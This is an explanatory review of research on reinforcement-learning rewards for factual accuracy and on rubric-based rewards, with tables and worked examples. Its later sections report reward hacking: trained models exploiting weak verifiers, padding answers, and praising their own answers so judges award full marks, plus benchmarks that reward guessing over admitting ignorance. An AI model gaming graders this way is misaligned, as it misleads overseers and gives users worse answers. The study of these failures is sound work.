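When a model answers from memory, without retrieved passages, its accuracy depends on which claims it makes and which it leaves out, and training can change both. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta used RL to train a small model to write long answers with fewer unsupported claims. Their main difficulty was the reward, because rewarding accuracy alone made answers more accurate but less relevant.

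The research focused particularly on *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Developers had mostly trained these models on mathematics and code, and their factual accuracy seemed to have suffered. Across six sets of questions, web searches supported an average of 55.0% of the claims made by DeepSeek-V3, but only 44.7% of those made by its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen 2.5 32B and the reasoning model QwQ 32B, the figures were 51.4% and 38.3%.

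### Checking an answer claim by claim

A mathematics problem has an answer to compare with, but "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" has thousands of acceptable answers. The Meta team therefore scored answers with VeriScore, a method that Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, developed for long texts. It has three steps:

1. *Extraction.* A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists the claims that someone could check, such as "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California". It uses the neighbouring sentences to replace words like "he" with names, and skips advice, opinions and fiction.
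2. *Search.* Each claim becomes a Google query, which returns up to ten results with their titles and short extracts.
3. *Verification.* A language model decides whether the results support every part of the claim. If they confirm that Huang founded the company in 1993 but say nothing about California, the claim is unsupported.

An answer's *factual precision* is the share of its claims that the search results support.

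Older methods tried to check everything in a text. SAFE, for example, extracted the claim "3.2 is a number". Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

An unsupported claim may still be true. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for fewer than 3%. The results were inconclusive for the other 42%, either because the claim was too vague or because no result mentioned some part of it. VeriScore treats contradicted and inconclusive claims alike, so using it as a reward favors claims that a search can easily confirm and could disadvantage true statements about obscure subjects.

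VeriScore also estimates recall, how much of the expected information an answer contains. It divides the number of supported claims by the median number of claims in all the models' answers to that kind of question. Chen and colleagues considered this median too arbitrary and counted supported claims instead. Other papers still use the full score, including *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

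The original software took about two minutes to check an answer because it did most steps one after another. The Meta team planned to generate four answers to each of roughly 4,000 questions, so checking all 16,000 in sequence would have taken 22 days. They extracted claims from all the sentences at once, ran the searches simultaneously and verified the claims in batches. This cut the time to under five seconds per answer, or about 22 hours in total. The checking needed 32 high-end GPUs, the same number as the training updates needed. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is another attempt to speed up the method.

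### The reward

For an answer with *F* supported claims out of *T*, the reward is:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*J*

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the logarithm makes each extra claim worth less than the one before. In the third, *J* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much the second and third terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

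Chen and colleagues call the third term relevance, although the judge also assesses general quality. The judge is the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, which writes its own answer and then picks the better of that answer and the one being scored.

An early experiment showed why the term was necessary. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model being trained replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It offered information about immigration law instead and gave a long list of correct facts. The answer scored well on precision and detail but hardly mentioned Wildes.

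Suppose λ is 0.01 and μ is 0.1. An irrelevant answer has 50 claims, all supported, and loses to the original model's answer. A relevant one has 45 supported claims out of 50 and wins:

- irrelevant: 50/51 + 0.01 × log 51 ≈ 1.020
- relevant: 45/51 + 0.01 × log 46 + 0.1 ≈ 1.021

The judge's preference therefore adds about as much to the reward as ten percentage points of precision. If the relevant answer had only 44 supported claims, its reward would fall to about 1.001 and the irrelevant answer would score higher.

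The formula also determines when adding a claim raises the expected reward. Without the detail term, the claim's chance of having support must be greater than *F*/(*T* + 1), which is 88% for the answer with 45 supported claims out of 50. Setting λ to 0.1 lowers this threshold to 79%, so a larger detail weight encourages the model to include claims it is less sure of.

As a side effect, adding 1 to the denominator makes the precision term slightly favour longer answers. One supported claim out of one scores 0.50, 10 out of 10 score 0.91, and 20 out of 20 score 0.95. Going from 10 supported claims to 20 adds 0.043 through this term, but only 0.006 through the detail term if λ is 0.01.

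### What each part of the reward did

The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason about facts before answering. For each of about 3,000 questions, they sampled ten answers and kept the one with the highest precision as a training example. They then trained the model with a version of GRPO on the other 4,000 or so questions, using different weights in the reward.

The table shows averages over six benchmarks. For the win rates, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's, so the original scores 50% by definition.

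| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
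| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone cut unsupported claims by more than half. The number of supported claims also increased, despite the common concern that precision rewards make models say less. The extra 1 in the denominator may have helped. However, GPT-4o rated the original model's answers better more often than not, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the trained model's answers containing facts less relevant to the question.

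Adding the detail term gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. The researchers looked at the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. General statements are easy to get right, so they raise precision and detail together. A developer who tracked only those two measures would have chosen this model.

Replacing detail with relevance raised the win rate to 54.4%, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with the precision-only reward. With all three terms and a small detail weight, the model gave about four more supported claims per answer and still beat the original slightly. With a larger detail weight, it made 88% more supported claims than the original, but its win rate fell below 50% again.

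The paper's main result is a model trained on precision and relevance, with the detail weight set to zero. The detail term therefore did not contribute to the reported 23% increase in supported claims.

Part of the gain in precision came from fine-tuning before RL, which raised precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, though it reduced supported claims to 17.5 per answer. The researchers also tried following fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of better and worse answers, instead of RL. DPO reached 67.8% precision, almost the same as the main model, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The DPO pairs reflected precision and not relevance, so a fairer comparison is with precision-only RL, which had a win rate of 43.5%. By that comparison, RL accounts for about six points of the main model's advantage in win rate over DPO, and the relevance term for about 11.

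### How far the result goes

About a third of the main model's claims were still unsupported. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half the claims in a typical answer were still unsupported. The win rate was 65.2% on one benchmark and 47.1% on another with deliberately hard questions.

The answers about Bellevue Hospital show that training improved accuracy but did not prevent repetition. The original model invented a founder, a founding date and a number of annual emergency visits, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left these out and correctly added that Bellevue began as an almshouse in 1736. But it gave the street address twice, described the almshouse twice, and explained that having one of the city's busiest emergency departments indicates a "critical role in urgent care". The copy-editors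 in the slop study would probably have marked these passages for density or structure, and the reward had no separate term for either.

The model's reasoning about the address in this answer contains the line "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before". The model had no search tool and could not have looked anything up, so the line is not evidence for the address, which may still be right.

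Chen and colleagues trained only one model, with eight billion parameters, and did not have people check the results. They cite an estimate of $4 per answer for human fact-checking. They used VeriScore for both the training reward and the final measurement, but with different language models inside it, and they also used different relevance judges for training and evaluation. These differences make it less likely that the model only learned to satisfy one particular judge, but they don't rule out a weakness shared by all versions of VeriScore, such as a tendency to favor claims that are easy to find online. GPT-4o's favorable judgments also don't prove that people would find the answers more useful.

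### All-or-nothing rewards

As with citation recall, a model can raise its precision by padding an answer with safe facts. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. (Tong Chen of the University of Washington is not the Chen who led the Meta study.) They compared the whole answer with web pages collected in advance and gave a reward of 1 if a verifier model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. An answer with 19 correct claims and one error therefore gets the same reward as one that is entirely wrong.

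This *binary retrieval-augmented reward* does not penalize claims that the search results neither confirm nor contradict, whereas VeriScore lowers the score for them. As a result, obscure true claims go unpenalized, but so do fabricated ones that no stored page contradicts. Because the verifier checks the whole answer at once, the method can process two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

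The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards. The hallucination rates below are the percentage of claims that are incorrect in long answers, and the percentage of answers that are incorrect for short questions. AlpacaEval is a benchmark that uses a language model to judge general helpfulness.

| Training reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval score |
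|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| LLM judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The LLM judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so training on such scores would do little to reduce errors.

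The binary reward reduced errors slightly more than VeriScore in long answers and far more in short ones, while preserving helpfulness. However, Tong Chen and colleagues do not describe a relevance term in their VeriScore reward. Their comparison resembles the Meta team's precision-only experiment, where the win rate also fell, so it does not show that a binary reward would beat one that combines precision with relevance.

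The binary reward cut the average number of claims in biographies from 30.0 to 13.6. Nearly all of the reduction was in incorrect claims, since the average number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

But a binary reward has a loophole, since the safest answer contains almost no information. With a weak penalty for moving away from the original model (the KL penalty), the model learned to give short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had been no better than stopping training early, but it was essential to this method.

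Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar reward without a KL penalty, and their models' answers became less detailed. When given a reference document, Qwen3-4B went from 8.5 claims per answer to 4.2, and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B from 14.2 to 5.4. The reward penalized thin answers by at most 0.2, so a terse, correct answer still scored at least 0.8 if its format was sound, while a detailed answer with one error scored no more than 0.

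They tried two other remedies. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge kept preferring short, accurate answers. Rewarding the number of claims directly made the answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy of the three methods.

It is also unclear how much the binary scale itself matters. Tong Chen and colleagues turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail reward with a threshold of 0.5, and helpfulness still fell. They conclude that the method works because it combines a binary score with a judgment of the whole answer. But in experiments by Wang and colleagues, a gradual reward did slightly better than a binary one on the accuracy of individual claims.

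### Rewards for covering the right content

Counting claims does not distinguish central facts from trivia. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each question its own list of required and optional key points. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points, and optional points count only once all the required ones are covered. For the question about Leon Wildes, a list might require his best-known cases, so general facts about immigration law would earn nothing.

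They combined this coverage score with a binary test of whether every sentence had support, and with a relevance judge like the Meta team's. The weights were 0.4 for coverage, 0.5 for support and 0.1 for relevance. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training reward | Answers with full support | Key-point coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
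| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the question called for. It also halved the win rate in creative writing, a worrying side effect of training meant to improve factual accuracy. Rewarding coverage alone made answers much fuller, but the share with support for every sentence fell below one in ten.

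The combined reward improved on the original model in every column, though by less than the best specialised reward in each. Compared with the support, detail and relevance reward, it gives better coverage but fewer fully supported answers. This comparison is not a fair test of the Meta team's method, because Wang and colleagues replaced its gradual precision score with their binary one and set the detail weight to 0.1, the value at which the Meta team had seen the win rate fall. A model can also learn to exploit key-point lists, as it can other rubrics.

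If a model must cover a point it doesn't know, it may have to guess. Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) avoid this in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* by basing the list of required points on what the model can already say. Before RL begins, they sample eight answers to each question from the original model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. After some filtering, the supported claims become that question's checklist.

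Suppose a checklist has ten facts, and a new answer states six correctly, contradicts one and omits three. Its recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and its precision on the checklist is 6/7, or about 0.86. The reward combines both with a third score for claims that are not on the checklist. A small model trained on supported and refuted claims produces the third score, so RL needs no web searches.

This design also gives recall a sensible denominator, the number of correct facts the model produced about that question. It cannot teach the model anything new, and the list omits any fact the model knows but did not mention in eight attempts. Li and colleagues report a better balance of precision and recall than with rewards based on FActScore, an older claim-checking method. Those rewards increased precision but reduced recall.

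### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

A model writing a long answer can avoid an error by leaving out a detail, but if it doesn't know the answer to a short question such as "When was Adam Kalai born?", it has to guess or say so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the field's usual tests lead models to guess.

Some factual errors originate in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. The analysis in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

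Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where a model that declines to submit a doubtful patch scores the same as one that submits a broken one.

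Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 answers and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first always guesses, so it gets about 64 right and 36 wrong. The second says "I don't know" 40 times, so it gets 60 right and none wrong. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the first model higher despite its false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The guesser's score becomes 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, and the cautious model still scores 60. Answering raises a model's expected score only if its confidence *p* is greater than *t*.

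The rewards in this section set very different thresholds for a short question:

| Scoring method | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering scores higher on average when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | above 0% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | above 10% |
| Kalai and colleagues, with *t* = 0.75 | 1 | −3 | 0 | above 75% |
| Tong Chen's binary reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |

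The binary reward has the opposite flaw to accuracy-only scoring, because it always gives "I don't know" the maximum score. Only the KL penalty discourages the model from declining every question. The combination worked fairly well in practice. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When instructed to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost knowledge.

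OpenAI's post about the same research, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives an example from two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test that grades short answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model scores higher on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. The two-point difference in accuracy is also smaller than the share of questions that are faulty, which OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* puts at roughly 3%.

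### Replies to the guessing argument

OpenAI has a stake in this argument because three of the paper's four authors worked there and the proposed scoring would favour its newer model. The arithmetic doesn't depend on who proposed it, but it applies only if developers train models to do well on these benchmarks or use the scores to choose between models.

Even then, guessing incentives would be only one cause of confident errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts this cause and adds others. Training on human preferences can reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right, and models have no built-in way to distinguish their own ignorance from true ambiguity in the question. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right half the time, a penalty for errors won't help it identify which ones to withhold.

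Penalizing errors can also reward too much caution. If SimpleQA deducted 1 point for each error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 and o4-mini −51. A program that always printed "I don't know" would beat both with a score of 0. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy and error rates at several confidence targets, which would reveal such a program because it would get nothing right even at a target of zero.

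The three-part reward fits long answers less well. Kalai and colleagues can include them by counting any answer that contains a falsehood as an error, but they acknowledge that it would be natural to consider the number of falsehoods. They also note that a model can express uncertainty by hedging, omitting a detail or asking a question, and that their three categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know" don't distinguish small slips from serious errors.

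There is also some evidence that a model needs to be told it can decline to answer, as well as rewarded for it. When Wang and colleagues gave their models a reward of 0.1 for declining, Qwen3-4B's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6% to 13.0%. They then trained a model on prompts, only half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know", and tested it on unanswerable questions without the instruction. It did not correctly decline any of them. The model had learned to admit ignorance when told that it could, so they recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt.

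## Grading rubrics as rewards, and how trained models exploited them

A good answer to most open-ended questions must be more than factually accurate. Advice about a child's fever, for example, must also be complete, safe and clear, and no program can check all of these qualities the way a test suite checks code. A language model can check them one at a time against a rubric, without the thousands of human comparisons needed to train a reward model.

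### The case for rubric rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate doctors should give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) during the first four hours. Its rubric has seven criteria:

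| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the right formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents (mEq) over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first, to avoid complications | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 |
| Mentions that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 |
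| Fails to mention the risks of correcting too fast | −1 |

The criteria with positive weights are worth 22 points in total. The only negative one is worth one point, and it penalizes an omission. An answer could add a false statement about some other treatment, or three paragraphs of padding, without losing points.

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubric rewards with a simpler reward, in which the same judge gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10. In relative terms, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In that method, the judge received the whole rubric and gave one mark. Adding up separate verdicts on each criterion did slightly less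 well.

Much of the benefit came from the reference answers. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, a model trained on overall marks scored 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and turning the reference answers into rubrics raised it to 35.9%. The rubrics therefore account for about a third of the total improvement.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes could have scored well in both training and testing. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable because multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but the gain was smaller.

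### Two verifiers and a panel

Several of the same researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, later tested how far rubric rewards can be trusted. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used this reward:

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

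The formula ignores minus signs when it adds up the weights, so the bicarbonate rubric's weights total 23. An answer scores (17 + 1)/23, or about 0.78, if it meets the first four criteria and mentions the risks of fast correction.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using either medical or science prompts and either a weak or a strong verifier. The 12,519 medical and 19,806 science training prompts came with rubrics from RubricHub, a dataset in which language models write the criteria. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, which is more expensive to run. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the results against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

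Before training the policy, the researchers compared each verifier with the panel's majority vote on the untrained model's answers.

| Verifier | Agreement, medical | Wrongly passed, medical | Agreement, science | Wrongly passed, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |

An 83% agreement rate might be acceptable for comparing finished models, but RL trains a model to produce more of any kind of answer that the verifier wrongly passes.

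The panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of 200 prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the pass-or-fail verdicts of the panel members and both verifiers with those of medical and science experts. They used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail". The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong verifier did as well as the panel, at about 80, and the weak one scored only a little lower, with 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The answers came from older GPT-4 models, so the test does not show how well any of these judges handle answers from a policy that RL has optimized against a verifier.

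### Errors by the verifier

A higher reward can mean that the policy has improved, that it has found more of the verifier's mistakes, or both. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit. They saved a copy of the policy every 25 training steps and tested it on 300 prompts. A criterion is newly credited if the verifier passes it now but failed it at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

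exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria, and the panel unanimously rejects four of them. The exploitation rate is 40%. If even one judge accepts one of those four, the rate falls to 30%, so requiring unanimity keeps the estimate low.

| Training run | Exploitation rate |
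|---|---|
| Medical, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong verifier | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The increase is better evidence of exploitation than the starting values. A verifier that makes random mistakes will pass some criteria that it failed at the previous checkpoint, even if the policy has not changed, and those mistakes count as exploitation. The weak verifier's reward also kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which strengthens the evidence from the increase. In the medical run, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and ended at about 0.36.

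Scores on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

Larger policies had the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak verifier on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Both earned more reward from the panel than the smaller model, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. All these runs included a light KL penalty.

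### Three kinds of verifier error

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which the verifier gave credit that the panel rejected. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case and sorted the descriptions into three groups. The examples below are invented and use the bicarbonate rubric.

| Error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion requires the patient's weight and several blood values. The answer uses only his weight and passes. |
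| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion requires a reason for the partial correction. The answer recommends 150 mEq without a reason and passes. |
| Matching the topic instead of the specific claim | 29.4% | The criterion requires about 150 mEq over four hours. The answer says to give bicarbonate cautiously and passes. |

The grading prompt told the verifier to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, with an exception for lists of examples, so unclear instructions probably do not explain the partial matches.

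The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were similar for both verifiers, in both domains and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that rubric checking has some basic weaknesses that better models share. Some of this similarity is also to be expected from the method, because one model described every error and another sorted the descriptions into a fixed set of categories.

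A policy can also exploit a verifier by praising its own answer. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric rewards increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested, and the judge sometimes gave these answers high scores. The researchers flagged 3,082 responses with such claims, which had an average rubric score of 0.83. Late in training, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of cases, which left no differences in rubric score for the model to learn from. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists self-praise, along with flattery and verbosity, among the exploits that affect rubric rewards.

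### A signal for when to stop training

Calculating the exploitation rate requires three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalization gap*, which uses only the policy and the rubrics. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it would write without it:

1. Put the rubric in the system prompt and have the policy write ten answers to each question.
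2. Calculate how probable the policy finds those answers with the rubric in the prompt, as an average log-probability for each fragment of text.
3. Calculate the same average for the same answers with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap shrinks towards zero. When the gap stops shrinking or widens again, further training is probably not helping.

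Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's highest reward. The weak verifier's reward could not be used to locate that peak, because it was still at or near its highest point when training ended.

The results do not fit one possible explanation, that longer answers closed the gap by adding predictable stock phrases. In the medical runs, answers grew more under the weak verifier (to 4.1 times their original length) than under the strong one (2.8 times), yet the gap stalled under the weak verifier and kept closing under the strong one.

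The practical benefit was modest in the runs where the researchers calculated it, which used medical prompts and the weak verifier. Stopping at the gap's best value lowered the panel reward by at most 0.13% compared with stopping at the ideal moment. Stopping when the weak verifier's reward peaked lowered it by between 0.45% and 1.81%.

A side result shows how much of rubric training consists of learning what graders look for. When the untrained model could see the medical rubric, the panel gave its answers an average score of 0.75. Without the rubric it scored 0.25, and training with the weak verifier never raised its score above 0.38. Some of this difference comes from copying, since many criteria contain the fact that the answer should state. But a model that already has most of the required skill could gain a lot of reward by guessing which topics the rubric will list and mentioning all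 of them.

The self-internalization gap also doesn't measure whether the rubric itself is good. If a bad answer satisfies the rubric, the gap will still close as the policy learns to write that answer.

### Gaps in the rubric

The strong verifier agreed with the panel about 92% of the time, so the medical run that used it shows what happens when the grading is mostly sound. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 prompts. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

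The same reversal usually occurred on individual prompts. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither way of judging produced a tie, the majority chose the trained model when judging with the rubric and the untrained model when judging without it.

The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows how the trained model's average scores differed from the untrained model's on the RubricHub prompts and on HealthBench.

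| Quality | Change, RubricHub | Change, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. Overall quality also fell in the other three runs, and fell further with the weak verifier than with the strong one. The trained model came closest to parity in the strong-verifier science run, where it won 37.6% of comparisons.

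The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench. The judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the 718 prompts without a tie, compared with 82% of the 432 RubricHub prompts.

Even without the rubric, the judges' prompt included instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness, to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer one with several errors, and to score conciseness. These are reasonable priorities for medical advice, but judges with a more neutral prompt might have favoured the untrained model less often.

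### Nine points for content, one for avoiding falsehood

Mahmoud and colleagues think the explanation lies partly in what the rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria met by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding something, such as medical errors or fabricated details, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%, which may be why the reversal was weaker there.

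The imbalance is understandable, because an expert can list the five symptoms an answer should mention but not every false or irrelevant thing it might say.

Suppose a rubric has nine points for content and one for avoiding falsehood. A concise, accurate answer that earns six content points scores seven in total, while a bloated answer that earns all nine content points but includes a false claim scores nine.

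| Points for avoiding falsehood | Concise, accurate answer | Bloated answer with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6 + 1)/10 = 0.70 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 | (6 + 5)/14 ≈ 0.79 | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 |

The concise answer scores higher only if avoiding falsehood is worth more than three points, the difference in content between the two.

The results of the strong-verifier medical run fit this account. The share of content criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers increased most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add "consult your doctor" to almost any medical answer, so this was probably among the easiest ways to earn reward.

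The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, so that differences in prompt difficulty would not distort the results. Answers that met more of the content criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more claims (0.44) and contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The number of criteria met had almost no correlation with the error rate (−0.01). Although the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims, and less from each claim being more likely to be wrong, readers still have to find more errors in a longer text.

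These are correlations, as the researchers acknowledge. Rubric scores, length and errors all increased during training, so we can't conclude from the figures that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline in quality.

### Would heavier penalties be enough?

Mahmoud and colleagues suggested testing their explanation by changing the weights of the rubric criteria. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same medical prompts and starting model. After training with ordinary rubric rewards, their model won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained one, as judged by GPT-5.4. Its answers had grown from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct had fallen from 46.6% to 25.5%. Giving more weight to the criteria about what to avoid raised the win rate to only 8.5%, and on HealthBench the win rate fell from 7.1%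 to 6.3%.

The worked example rests on two assumptions that may explain why this did so little. The first is that the verifier notices the false claim. If the verifier misses it, the bloated answer also gets the five points for accuracy and scores 14/14, further ahead of the concise answer than before. The second is that the rubric has a criterion covering falsehood in general. Many real criteria penalize a specific mistake, such as inventing eligibility rules, and a model can avoid that mistake but make another. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the negative criteria from their rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggested that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a rubric should penalize.

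*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues instead that the main fault lies in adding up the criteria, because an answer that misses the most important decision can make up the points with easy additions. The researchers tested this before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculating the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point.

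Training had the effect these figures would predict. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set, written by physicians, that measures whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in verbose text.

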